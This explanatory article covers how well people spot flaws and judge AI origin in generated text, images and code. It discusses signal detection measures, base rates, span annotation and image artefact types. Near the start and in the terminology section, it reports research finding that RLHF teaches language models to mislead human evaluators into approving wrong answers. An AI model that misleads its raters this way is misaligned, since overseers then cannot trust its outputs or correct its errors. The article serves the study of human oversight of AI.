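# How well people spot errors and flaws in AI-generated text, images and code

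## What raters are asked to find and how their success is measured

People check some AI output, including text, images and code, before anyone relies on it. Some of these people work as raters (also called annotators or evaluators) for the companies that build the AI systems. Others check AI output as part of another job, such as a programmer who reviews code that an assistant wrote, an editor who approves a draft, or an intelligence analyst who decides whether a photograph is genuine. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers also collect people's judgements of a model's answers and train the model towards answers that people rate highly. If raters keep overlooking some kind of mistake, training will do little to remove it and may well reward it.

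Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave each evaluator a long passage, a question about it, two possible answers, and a language model's argument for the one it had chosen. The evaluator had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For code, they gave students a programming problem and a model-written program, and allowed ten minutes to decide whether the program worked. The students could write and run their own test cases. For images, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, showed US government analysts one picture at a time, with no time limit, and asked whether it was a real photograph or AI-generated. The analysts could explain their answers in a text box, where one noted that chair seats don't usually levitate.

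### Origin, flaws and correctness

The analysts made an *origin judgement* by deciding whether a person or an AI system had made the item (a photographer counts as a person). The evaluators in the reading and programming experiments made a *correctness judgement* by deciding whether an answer or a program was right as a whole. The analyst who noticed the chair also did some *flaw finding*, which means locating and naming what is wrong. A flaw finder looks for an *anomaly*, which is anything wrong, malformed or implausible, such as a false statement, a sixth finger or a bug. An anomaly left over from the way a system generated the item, like garbled lettering on a shop sign, is an *artefact*.

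Finding flaws is a different task from judging whether something is AI-generated, though people often confuse the two because some flaws, such as a sixth finger, are also signs of AI generation. A flawless AI image contains no errors that could indicate its origin, and a page written by a human can be full of them. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), a large comparison, found defects in both kinds of program. The human code was more complex in structure and prone to design and maintenance problems, while the AI code was simpler and more repetitive, with unused constructs, hardcoded debugging and a higher share of severe security vulnerabilities. A reviewer who finds a bug therefore learns little about who wrote the program. To show their analysts that real images also have flaws, Kamali and colleagues included real photographs with compression and focus defects in the training slides.

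Finding flaws is also a different task from judging correctness. A reviewer can reject a program after one failed test without knowing which line is at fault, and a rater can spot a real error in an argument whose conclusion is right.

When the same people attempt two of the tasks on the same material, their scores differ. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes an experiment in which Spitale and colleagues showed 697 people true and false tweets, some from real users and some from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The participants could not tell which tweets came from the model, but they were good at recognising false tweets as false, scoring 0.92 on the human-written ones and 0.89 on GPT-3's.

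Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Interrupting the Chain*, had 504 people rate news fragments on separate sliders, one for human or machine and another for legitimate or fake. Participants identified 58.4% of the AI-made content as machine-made and 68.1% of the fake content as fake. The gap was wider for AI-written items that were true, of which participants recognised 44.6% as machine-made and 65.8% as legitimate. The two judgements were not wholly independent, though. Participants recognised AI text more often when it was false (58.6% of the time), which suggests that some of them treated text that seemed fake as more likely to be machine-written. The newest model in the set was GPT-4o, which has long been superseded, so these rates will have changed.

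### Hits, false alarms and suspicion

Percentages like these are hard to interpret because they depend both on how well a rater can tell the items apart and on how readily the rater reports a flaw. Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory, a method that began with experiments on perception, such as asking listeners whether they had heard a tone. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard formulas and also applies the method to juries, medical diagnosis and factory inspection.

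When a rater has to flag flawed items, flagging a flawed item is a *hit* and letting one through is a *miss*. Flagging a sound item is a *false alarm*, and letting one through is a *correct rejection*. The hit rate is the share of flawed items flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items flagged. The same terms apply when a rater has to identify AI-made items, with "AI-made" replacing "flawed" and "human-made" replacing "sound".

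In this theory, every item gives the rater some amount of internal evidence, roughly how wrong it looks. Flawed items look more wrong on average, but some sound items look odd and some flawed ones look fine. The rater flags any item whose evidence exceeds a personal threshold, called the *criterion*. Lowering the threshold catches more flaws but also raises more false alarms. To catch more flaws with fewer false alarms, the rater has to get better at telling flawed items from sound ones.

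Two numbers describe this. The first, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the average flawed item and the average sound one, in standard deviations. The second, c, is the position of the criterion relative to the neutral point, where the rater favours neither answer:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into standard deviations on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A d′ of 0 means the rater cannot tell the two kinds apart. The value of c is positive for raters who are reluctant to flag and negative for those who are eager to.

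A rater with a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 20% has a d′ of about 1.37 and a c of about 0.16, since z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.20) is −0.84. This rater has moderate skill and is slightly reluctant to flag. A second rater with the same d′ but a c of −0.5 flags much more readily, with a hit rate of 88% and a false-alarm rate of 43%. Although the two are equally skilled, the second would seem far better if judged only on hits and far worse if judged only on false alarms.

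The same arithmetic is informative on real data. In *Distinguishing LLM-generated from Human-written Code by Contrastive Learning* (2024), developers took 58.86% of ChatGPT's code for human work and 41.59% of human code for ChatGPT's. In signal detection terms that is a hit rate of 41.14% and a false-alarm rate of 41.59%, so d′ is about −0.01 and c about 0.22: no ability to separate the two, and a lean towards answering "human". Kamali's analysts leaned the other way before their training. One group of them correctly labelled 78% of AI images and 67% of real ones, which works out at a d′ of about 1.2 and a c of about −0.17. (That uses the group's average rates. Averaging each person's own d′ can give a somewhat different figure.)

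Suspicion can also vary between people without much difference in skill. Participants in *Interrupting the Chain* who knew more about fake news were somewhat more inclined to suspect a machine (a correlation of 0.20), but their accuracy was hardly any better. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) makes that result less certain, because it used the same rating site and reported a correlation of 0.35 between familiarity with fake news and accuracy about origin. But it also sorted its participants into "Skeptics", who gave low trust to everything, and "Believers", who gave high trust to everything, which sounds like a difference of criterion.

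A hit rate with no false-alarm rate beside it cannot measure skill at all. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026), 61.6% of participants correctly said that the dialogue they had read involved AI. But an AI system had generated every dialogue in the study. People who said "AI" about 61.6% of everything they ever read would have scored just as well. (What the study can show is that naming the source correctly was unrelated to how credible people found the content.)

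d′ has weak points of its own. It is independent of the criterion only if the evidence follows a bell curve for both kinds of item, with the same spread, and plain yes/no answers give no way of checking this. It also breaks down at perfect scores, because z(100%) is infinite. The usual repair, the log-linear correction, adds half an item to the count of hits and of false alarms and one to the number of items of each kind. This can matter a lot. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), one AI model flagged every AI portrait, and the correction moved its d′ from 5.50 to 3.41. Each human participant in that study judged ten real and ten AI portraits, which means that even someone with no errors would get a corrected d′ of only 3.38. The top score depends on the length of the test.

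### When flaws are rare

Neither d′ nor c says how often a flag will turn out to be right. That depends on the *base rate*, the share of items that really are flawed. Give the rater with 70% hits and 20% false alarms a batch of 1,000 outputs, of which 2% are flawed:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Sound | 196 | 784 | 980 |
| Total | 210 | 790 | 1,000 |

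The rater catches 14 of the 20 flawed outputs, but only 14 of the 210 flags, about 7%, are right. If half of the outputs were flawed, 78% of the same rater's flags (350 of 450) would be right. More suspicion would push the 7% lower, because the second rater would catch about 18 of the 20 flawed outputs but also flag roughly 419 sound ones. These figures assume that the hit rate stays the same when flaws are rare, which is optimistic because raters tend to become less watchful when there is seldom anything to find.

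Raw accuracy hides most of this. The rater in the table judges 79.8% of the outputs correctly, while a rater who accepts everything without reading it judges 98% correctly and catches no flaws. Experimenters usually avoid this problem by using equal numbers of each kind of item, so that anyone who always answers "human" scores exactly 50% and has a d′ of zero. On such a test, the rater with 70% hits and 20% false alarms scores 75%. Balancing the items fixes only the worst of the problem, because the proportion correct on a yes/no test still shifts with the criterion.

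Some tests are unbalanced, such as *Can Humans Tell?*, in which about 98% of the fragments came from language models. This suited the study's aim of comparing the models with one another. Someone who always answered "machine" would have been right about 98% of the time, so the paper sensibly compared average slider ratings of human and machine text instead. It found no significant difference and concluded that people cannot reliably tell the two apart. But if participants saw the items in proportion, only around 46 of the 2,318 judgements were of human writing, which is weak evidence for such a firm conclusion. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review of 30 studies of whether people can tell who or what made something, gives the general conclusion better support. In 17 of those studies, with 2,285 participants in total, the researchers could not say with confidence that people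 beat chance.

### One item at a time or two side by side

In the tests described so far, the rater judges one item at a time. In a side-by-side test, which psychologists call two-alternative forced choice, the rater sees two items and picks out the one that is AI-made or flawed. *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* (Chein and colleagues, 2024) used both formats. Participants judged 96 single texts, half of them written by humans, and in between chose the human comment from each of 48 pairs of social media comments.

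Side-by-side tests are easier than judging single items, as signal detection theory predicts. The rater only has to pick the odder of the two items, so there is no threshold to set too high or too low. If the assumptions behind d′ hold, the expected share of right choices is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ turns standard deviations back into a proportion. For a d′ of 1.37 that gives about 83%, against the 75% that the same rater scores on single items. Scores of 83% from pairs in one study and 75% from single items in another may therefore reflect the same ability.

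Raters can still be biased when comparing two items. They may favour the one on the left or the one that comes first. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), a study of the Turing test in which interrogators compare human and AI responses, uses c for the tendency to choose one of the two intervals over the other. This differs from the c that describes a rater's readiness to suspect AI.

Kamali and colleagues had analysts judge images one at a time but also scored their answers in pairs. Most images had a counterpart of the other kind, real or AI-generated, with similar content, and the researchers counted how often an analyst got both right. Someone who calls everything AI would score zero on this measure, and coin-flipping would yield 25%. Before training, the group that scored 78% and 67% on the two kinds of image got both right for 58% of pairs.

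A rater can also give a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no. Wen's evaluators chose among 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% confidence that an output was correct, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as approval. Moving that cutoff would change the hit rate and the false-alarm rate together, so a rating scale contains several criteria at once. Payment can also shift the answers. On the programming task, an evaluator who answered 50% earned $2, and so did one who answered 75% and was wrong, so an unsure evaluator lost nothing by choosing 75% over 50%. Wen and colleagues designed the payments this way on purpose and warn against reading the confidence levels as true probabilities.

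For RLHF, raters often compare two answers side by side and say which is better. Unlike in some other side-by-side tasks, there is no guarantee that exactly one answer is good, so an answer can win even when both are wrong.

### Where the right answers come from

Every score above needs a *reference label*, the answer that researchers treat as true when they mark the rater. When raters judge an item's origin, the label comes from the item's history. Researchers generate the AI items themselves, but they also have to make sure that the human items are really human-made, which gets harder as AI material spreads. In *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026) used paintings by known artists and object photographs uploaded before 2017 as the human-made items.

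There is no such record for correctness. In the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, the right answer was the one that a group of three to five readers had settled on without a time limit. In the programming experiment, a program was correct if it passed all the unit tests for its problem, 34 on average. A unit test runs the program on one input and checks the result. In a pilot, the students themselves wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. So the study compares hurried judgement with slower or more thorough judgement. That is a sensible comparison, but a program can pass all its tests and still have bugs, and reference labels contain errors too.

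Flaw finding is the hardest task to score, because someone has to know every flaw in advance. Researchers can plant errors (seeded errors), so they know exactly how many there are. Or they can ask other people to mark the words or region where something is wrong and treat those marks as the truth. If a rater then finds a real flaw that the markers missed, it counts as a false alarm. Origin tests avoid this problem because raters only have to say whether AI made the item. A rater who correctly calls an image AI-generated scores a hit, even if the reason was an ordinary shadow.

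### The same word for different things

Langer and colleagues count a hit when a child recognises human work as human, and a false alarm when a child takes AI work for human. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* defines hits and false alarms the same way. Kamali and colleagues reverse these definitions, as does *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, which counts a hit when a participant calls a synthetic face synthetic.

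Swapping the definition of a hit doesn't change d′, so the children's average of −0.077, slightly worse than guessing, can be compared with a d′ from any study of origin. But the hit rate becomes a different quantity, and c changes sign. A negative c means a lean towards "human" in the voice study and a lean towards "AI" in Kamali's. The children leaned towards "human" even though the experimenters had told them that exactly half of the items came from the machine.

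*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* defines hits and false alarms in a stranger way. Its participants sorted real from synthetic faces with guidance that was sometimes wrong. A hit is a correct answer after correct guidance, and a false alarm is an incorrect answer after incorrect guidance. Because there were only two possible answers, the participant agreed with the guidance in both cases. Taken literally, the paper's negative c measures willingness to follow the guidance, although the paper interprets it as a lean towards answering "real".

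Studies of code and correctness also define "positive" in different ways. In *Validating LLM-Generated Programs with Metamorphic Prompt Testing* (2024), a true positive is a faulty program that the method reports as faulty, so a false positive is a false alarm. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), "positive" means correct code, so a false positive is buggy code that the reviewer accepts. Wen and colleagues also use "false positive" for a wrong output that a person approves, so their main finding, a rise in false positives after RLHF, is a rise in missed errors.

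"Sensitivity" has different meanings in medicine and psychology. Medical papers use it for the hit rate and call one minus the false-alarm rate "specificity", so the rater in the worked example has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80%. Psychologists use "sensitivity" for d′, which is 1.37 for the same rater.

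## Finding errors in generated text

### Five ways to catch a flaw

Suppose a chatbot summarises a company's annual report and makes five mistakes. One sentence is garbled, and the reader only has to notice the odd wording. The last paragraph contradicts the second, so the reader has to remember what the second said. A sales figure differs from the one in the report, which the reader can catch only by comparing the two documents. The summary calls Sydney the capital of Australia, and the reader has to know that the capital is Canberra. It also cites a newspaper article that doesn't exist, which the reader can discover only by looking it up.

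Readers most often skip the last three checks. A garbled sentence is easy to notice, but a false sales figure looks the same as a true one, so nothing in the text prompts the reader to open the annual report. Checking every figure that looks fine takes far longer than reading the summary. A reader who already knows a fact needs no extra time to check it, but one who never learned Australia's capital has no reason to question a claim that it is Sydney. A confident tone makes it even easier to read on without checking.

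Catching most chatbot mistakes requires checking the reply against the facts or against what the user supplied. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) covers 800 pairs of a user's message and a chatbot's reply, all from real conversations. Of these, 251 (31.4%) contained a *hallucination*, which is false or unfounded content that a model presents as if it were sound. In 157 pairs, the reply conflicted with the facts, so the user would have had to know them already or look them up. In 85, it conflicted with what the user had supplied, so the user would have had to compare the two. The other 9 replies conflicted with something earlier in the conversation.

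Users' own accounts are a poor guide to how many hallucinations they catch, because people can only describe the ones they noticed. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had come across hallucinations, and over half of those said that poor content had alerted them. Another 14% weren't sure whether they had come across any, including a participant who wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

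### What readers marked in early models' text

Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, used a method called Scarecrow, in which ordinary readers marked every problem they could find in short news paragraphs. The study tested two sizes of GPT-2, a news-writing model called Grover, and GPT-3. These models are long out of date, and so are the error rates, but the study is still useful for showing which kinds of error readers find.

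Each paragraph had 80 to 145 words and punctuation marks and continued the opening sentence of a real news article. A model wrote most of them, and the rest came from the original articles. Readers did not know which was which. For each problem they found, they highlighted the smallest stretch of text that contained it, chose one of ten types, rated its severity from 1 to 3 and explained what was wrong, a method called *span annotation*. Readers earned $40 for a training course that ended with a test, and those who scored at least 90 out of 100 could mark paragraphs for $3.50 each. Ten people marked each paragraph, because pilot rounds had shown that any one reader had only a low to moderate chance of finding a given error. In total, readers marked 41,862 spans in 1,308 paragraphs.

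Eight of the ten types are errors. The table below covers the words that readers marked with each error. "Second reader agreed" is the share of those words that at least two readers marked with the same error. "One reader's recall" is the average share of the words marked by the other nine readers that a single reader also marked.

| Error type | Example | What the reader must do | Second reader agreed | One reader's recall |
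|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar and usage | "Emoticons" where "emotions" belongs | Notice odd wording | 30% | 4% |
| Incoherent | A husband draws a map of cheese toast on the toast | Notice odd wording | 49% | 15% |
| Redundant | The same complaint twice in one sentence | Remember earlier text | 38% | 35% |
| Self-contradiction | Layoffs, but no plans to cut working hours | Remember earlier text | 26% | 9% |
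| Off-prompt | An opening about dogs, then a visit to the dentist | Compare with the opening sentence | 61% | 31% |
| Bad math | £1,000 converted to $18,868 | Know the rate or do the sum | 30% | 14% |
| Commonsense | A spa that makes dresses | Know how the world works | 20% | 2% |
| Encyclopedic | Justin Trudeau as prime minister of Japan | Know the fact | 12% | 3% |

Dou and colleagues also report Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. It ranged from 0.71 to 0.99. The 0.99 was for bad math, and it mostly reflects readers agreeing that nothing was wrong, because about 99% of the words carried no bad-math mark. Dou and colleagues warn about this, and the lower figures in the table better describe how well readers find flaws.

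Readers did poorly on factual errors in the table, as one would expect if they rely on what they already know. Off-prompt errors look like an exception, because readers agreed on them most even though spotting them requires comparing the text with a source. The source was a single sentence directly above the paragraph, and people seem quite willing to compare when it only takes a glance. The very low recall for grammar errors is harder to explain. Readers may disagree about which slips are worth marking, since agreement was even lower when the researchers included minor ones.

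The remaining two types are for text that a reader can't judge unaided. "Technical jargon" marks specialist vocabulary, and "needs Google" marks a claim that the reader would have to look up. The researchers told readers not to look these claims up, because the task was to classify problems rather than check facts. Together, the ten readers made an average of about 1,268 marks per sample of 50 GPT-3 paragraphs. About 483 of these were "needs Google" and only about 14 were encyclopedic errors. So for every mark on a claim that a reader knew to be false, there were roughly 36 on claims that a reader could not vouch for. It is unknown how many of the "needs Google" claims were false.

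Larger models and models trained on news text made fewer encyclopedic, commonsense and incoherence errors. The share of text covered by off-prompt, grammar and maths errors stopped falling between the larger GPT-2 and GPT-3. The smallest model contradicted itself less than most of the others. Dou and colleagues think this is because its text was so incoherent that it seldom made a point clear enough to contradict. GPT-3 repeated itself about as often as the smaller models, but at greater length, rephrasing one idea over several sentences. Readers marked "needs Google" and jargon most often in the human-written paragraphs, presumably because real news contains many names and figures.

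The number of errors readers marked also depended heavily on how GPT-3 picked each next word. When it always took the most likely word, with a penalty for words it had already used, readers marked about as few errors in its text as in the real articles. One of the researchers then reread 160 of the marks, ten of each error type from each source. From this sample, an estimated 48% of the marks on GPT-3's text were legitimate, compared with 9% of those on the human text. The totals had been similar because readers kept marking things when there was little wrong to find. This is an example of the base-rate problem, although the 9% rests on one person's careful reading.

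### Where the machine takes over

*RoFT* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which players read a passage that starts with a human-written sentence and may switch to a language model's text at some point. Players see up to ten sentences, one at a time, and have to stop at the first machine-written one. They earn five points for the exact sentence, one point fewer for each sentence they are late, and nothing if they stop too early.

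*Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022), a larger study of the game, analysed 21,646 rounds played by students on a university AI course. Most of the machine text came from versions of GPT-2. Choosing from ten possible answers, the players picked the exact boundary 23.4% of the time, against 10% by chance. When the passage contained machine text, they stopped somewhere within it 72.3% of the time, against about 50% by chance. They averaged 2.08 points a round.

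The researchers also included rounds in which the passage jumped to a different news article. Players averaged only 2.75 points out of five on these rounds, which the researchers had expected to be trivial. Many of these students, then, either flagged the text too early or did not react promptly to a total change of subject.

Players also gave a reason for each choice. Those who cited grammar did worst, averaging 1.78 points, while those who said that a sentence broke common sense, was irrelevant or contradicted an earlier sentence averaged more than 2.5. Checking a sentence's meaning worked better than checking its grammar, which makes sense given that people make grammar mistakes too. Recipes were the easiest genre. They began with an ingredients list, so players could catch a step that added cream when the list had none. Readers could similarly check for Scarecrow's off-prompt errors by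 comparing the text with the prompt.

Agreement between players was low (an alpha of 0.25), though it reached 0.40 among the best tenth. A follow-up with GPT-3 found no reliable difference from GPT-2. Dugan and colleagues attributed this mostly to the format, since a player who sees one sentence at a time has less context.

Players of the game look for flaws and judge whether a human or a machine wrote the text, but only their judgement of who wrote it counts towards the score. A player who spots a real mistake in a human sentence gets no points.

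### Factual errors and invented references

Text from newer models has fewer obvious faults, and researchers now often test readers by planting errors. *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, published in September 2026, reports a study in which 639 participants checked AI-assisted student writing that contained 12 planted errors. These included invented citations, logical fallacies, and conclusions that did not match the evidence. Participants caught 53.9% of the errors on average. The best of the four experimental groups caught 61.2%, and the others caught between 50.8% and 52.5%. The analysis controlled for false alarms, which makes it less likely that the best group did better merely by flagging more passages.

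How well these readers detected errors depends on their false alarm rate as well as their 53.9% hit rate. Their d′ would be about 0.94 if they also flagged 20% of the sound passages, but only about 0.10, close to guessing, if they flagged half of them.

*How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) reports much better performance. Its 27 participants each judged 120 items while researchers recorded their brain activity. Participants were right 84.3% of the time, which is a d′ of about 2 for someone with no bias towards either answer. They did best when the model had got the relation between things wrong and worst when it had got an attribute wrong, though the differences were small. The setting probably explains much of the difference from the student essays, because someone who has to judge every item can't skip a check as easily as someone reading an essay from start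 to finish.

Expert readers flag more problems in AI-generated text, but that doesn't always mean they find more real errors. In *Feasibility of a Specialized Large Language Model for Postgraduate Medical Examination Preparation*, medical examiners and exam candidates checked an AI model's answers. The examiners noted departures from the expected answer in 67.5% of the responses they read, and the candidates in 31.3%. The examiners flagged hallucinations in 22.9% and the candidates in 14.9%, a difference that chance could explain. The study had no separate list of the real errors, so the examiners' higher numbers could reflect greater knowledge or just stricter standards. Knowledge is probably part of it, since candidates can't notice a departure from an answer they haven't learned yet.

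Invented references are particularly hard to spot, because knowing the field may not be enough. A model often assembles them from parts of genuine publications. Joe Shockman, who runs Grounded AI, calls them "Frankenstein" citations in an article that Longreads excerpts. The author and journal may both be real, so only looking the reference up reveals that it is fake. Such citations have got into court filings and scientific papers, and Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the rate for 2023 as only one in 2,828.

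### Judging who wrote it

Most studies of readers and AI text have tested whether people can tell that a machine wrote it, rather than whether they can find its errors. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) gave 780 online workers five texts each (stories, news articles or recipes). Some workers saw human text mixed with GPT-2's, and others saw it mixed with GPT-3's. They rated each text on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated". Workers were right 57.9% of the time in the GPT-2 group and 49.9% in the GPT-3 group, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

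People did worse with GPT-3 than with GPT-2 mainly because they recognised less of the generated text. Averaged over the three kinds of text, the hit rate fell from about 48% to about 36%, while the false-alarm rate, worked out from the share of "human" answers, rose only from about 32% to 35%. That makes d′ about 0.42 for GPT-2 and almost zero for GPT-3. Both groups leaned towards answering "human", the GPT-3 group more strongly. The GPT-3 group was no less confident, though, and still chose a "definitely" option about half the time.

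Clark and colleagues then sorted 150 of the explanations from people who had judged GPT-3's text. About 47% of the points concerned form, such as spelling or tone, and only 25% concerned what the text meant. One person wrote, "Usually AI has terrible grammer and messes up." Such mistakes are the easiest flaws to notice, but GPT-3 made few of them. Others drew opposite conclusions from the same features, with some taking formal writing as a sign of a machine and others as a sign of a person.

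For *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2025) collected 100 Japanese comments that members of the public had sent to government agencies, and had seven AI systems write 350 more. A statistical classifier distinguished the human comments from the AI ones with 99.8% accuracy using *stylometry*, which measures writing habits such as how often a writer uses particular function words and phrase patterns. The researchers then showed 403 people one comment from each AI system and one by a person. People called the AI comments "AI" 44% of the time on average, and the human comment 48% of the time. They cited phrasing, word endings, conjunctions and punctuation as reasons for their answers.

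Some of these cues sound like the ones the classifier used, but a classifier can count every conjunction in 450 texts, while a reader gets only an impression from one. So the texts did contain evidence of their origin, and readers couldn't use it. (The classifier also had the advantage of learning from comments that the same systems had written under the same kind of instructions, which makes 99.8% an optimistic figure for text from elsewhere.)

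The comment by OpenAI's o1 fooled the most people, with 59.3% taking it for human work. Zaitsu and colleagues suggest that more advanced models fool more people, but the survey included only one comment from each system, so the topic of o1's comment may have made it sound human.

Asking readers to explain their decisions doesn't seem to make them much more accurate. In *TURING* (2026), annotators could pick descriptors to justify their decisions. They associated monotony and poor cohesion with AI, but using the descriptors had very little effect on accuracy. Practice improved accuracy by only 0.1–0.2%.

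### Are readers really no better than chance?

*Is it Cake or is it AI?*, a review by Mark Louie Ramos, found that people are unreliable at judging whether a person or an AI made something, with especially poor results for text. Only two of the 24 estimates of accuracy for text were clearly above 50%.

However, the review's method makes that result very hard to achieve. Ramos worked out the margin of error for each study from the number of raters, ignoring how many texts each of them had judged. Under this rule, a study with *n* raters counts as above chance only if its accuracy exceeds

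0.5 + 0.98/√*n*

The threshold is 72% with 20 raters and 85% with eight. With three or fewer, it is above 100%, so even a perfect score would not reach it. Ten of the 21 text studies in the review had 20 raters or fewer.

In one of these studies, two people who assess applicants to a physical therapy course identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. The review's formula gives them a range of roughly 33% to 100%. That would be appropriate if each had given a single answer, as two expert poets apparently did in another study when they both picked out an AI poem. But the assessors each judged many texts, and the formula ignores most of that evidence. Two assessors can't show what assessors in general can do, but it would be strange to class their results as "no better than chance".

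The problem affects the middling studies too. In seven of them, which used personal statements, essays and scientific writing, average accuracy was 58%, weighted by number of raters. Combined into a single study with 178 raters, they would just pass the review's own test, but 58% would still be a poor result for anyone who wanted to rely on it.

The search also had gaps. Ramos used one database, Scopus, and screened only the first 1,200 of 22,541 records, sorted by relevance, stopping when the last hundred had yielded nothing. He acknowledges both limits. His list omits studies such as *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays*, in which 35 experts judged pairs of essays side by side and got 48 of 69 decisions right (70%). That result would have passed his test, but the same ability would give about 64% on essays judged one at a time.

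The larger studies in the review support a weaker version of its conclusion. In one, 151 consumers judged restaurant reviews with 53.2% accuracy, and in another, 565 people did about as well as guessing when they judged whether social media accounts were bots. But 576 Hungarian readers correctly identified who had written stories 66% of the time. Most untrained readers seem to do slightly better than guessing at best, though results vary widely between texts and between people. Frequent chatbot users, for instance, can be much better.

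AI-generated text is sometimes easy to recognise. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators read answers to questions about medicines and recognised the chatbot's as AI-generated in 69, 70 and 70 cases out of 70. These are only hit rates, so they don't measure how often the evaluators mistook doctors' answers for AI-generated ones. Length was an obvious clue, since the chatbot's answers had a median of 186 words and the doctors' had a median of 77.

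## Finding flaws in generated images

Most flaws in an image are visible, such as a hand with six fingers or a shadow that points towards the lamp, whereas readers can find many mistakes in a text only by looking something up. To notice a flaw in an image, the viewer still has to look at the right spot and know what should be there.

Researchers mostly study how well people find flaws in generated images indirectly, by asking them whether a picture is AI-generated and inferring from their scores which flaws they notice. These scores can miss flaws that viewers notice but attribute to the camera. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of deepfakes (realistic fake videos of people) whose participants noticed artefacts but rarely connected them with manipulation.

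### How a viewer inspects an image

People form a useful first impression within about a second. When Kamali and colleagues showed pictures for one second each, viewers judged 72% correctly. Unlimited time raised accuracy on the AI-generated pictures by only about ten percentage points. *Human vs. AI* (2024) concluded that people can doubt a picture without seeing an artefact in it, based on how often participants chose "general impression" as the main reason for their judgement.

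The viewer then inspects particular places more closely. Human vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, so people have to move their eyes to see details, and an eye tracker can record where they look. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* (Resulbegoviq, Hlebec and colleagues, 2026) reviews 23 studies that tracked people's eyes as they viewed AI-generated text, images, video or interactive material. The basic measurement is the *fixation*, a pause during which the eye takes in detail. Researchers record how soon the first fixation lands on a region, how long the eyes spend there in total (the *dwell time*) and whether they return. The route from one fixation to the next is a *scanpath*. Some studies also measure pupil size, which increases with mental effort but also changes with brightness and tiredness.

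Contrast and novelty attract viewers' attention, and viewers' expectations also affect where they look. Someone who has heard that AI systems draw hands badly will probably check the hands.

To recognise a flaw, viewers also have to compare the image with what they know about bodies, light and objects. Almost everyone knows how many fingers a hand has, but fewer know how taut a guitar's strings should look or where a Ukrainian soldier wears the flag.

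An eye tracker records where people look, but it can't record whether they notice a flaw. A viewer can look straight at a hand without noticing its sixth finger, or notice something odd without looking directly at it. A long look at a face may mean that the viewer has found a flaw or is still unsure. Researchers therefore also need people's answers or explanations.

Resulbegoviq and colleagues found no consistent gaze pattern across text, images and video in the studies they reviewed. Where the studies allowed an interpretation, longer viewing was associated with difficulty, uncertainty or checking more often than with liking. Realistic synthetic media was still hard to identify when people inspected it closely, so looking in the right place isn't always enough. The studies averaged about 34 participants each (778 in total), and many were reported with too little detail about how the AI material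 was made and chosen.

### Five classes of artefact

To sort the flaws that AI image generators produce, Kamali and colleagues collected descriptions from research papers, public guides to spotting AI images, and forums where people swap tips for making them. They then revised their list as they generated pictures of their own and read viewers' comments on them. They ended up with five classes:

| Class | Example | Share of harder AI images with it | Share of viewers' comments that mention it |
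|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomical implausibility | A woman's neck is far too long | 51.4% | 61% |
| Stylistic artefact | Skin looks waxy or glossy | 39.0% | 30% |
| Functional implausibility | A backpack strap merges into a jacket | 58.7% | 21% |
| Violation of physics | A mirror shows a face turned the wrong way | 9.2% | 15% |
| Sociocultural implausibility | Mourners wear bathing suits at a funeral | 5.5% | 4% |

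The functional class includes garbled lettering, misshapen buttons and unusable objects. An image can have flaws from several classes, and a comment can mention more than one class, so neither column adds up to 100%.

The third column comes from the researchers' annotations of 218 images that viewers had judged correctly less than 80% of the time. The fourth comes from 34,675 comments in which viewers explained why they thought an image was AI-generated. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, sorted these comments by theme.

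Viewers commented on bodies far more than on objects, although functional flaws were the most common kind in the harder images. But the two columns cover different sets of images, because viewers also commented on easy ones, where a mangled hand may have been the obvious flaw to mention. GPT-3.5 may also have misread some of the comments.

Another result from the experiment supports the idea that people tend to overlook functional flaws. Viewers' accuracy was between 40% and 60%, close to guessing, on 32.8% of the images with functional flaws, compared with 21.4% of those with anatomical flaws and 22.4% of those with stylistic flaws. Average accuracy hardly differed, though, at about 64% for images with functional flaws and about 65% for those with anatomical or stylistic ones.

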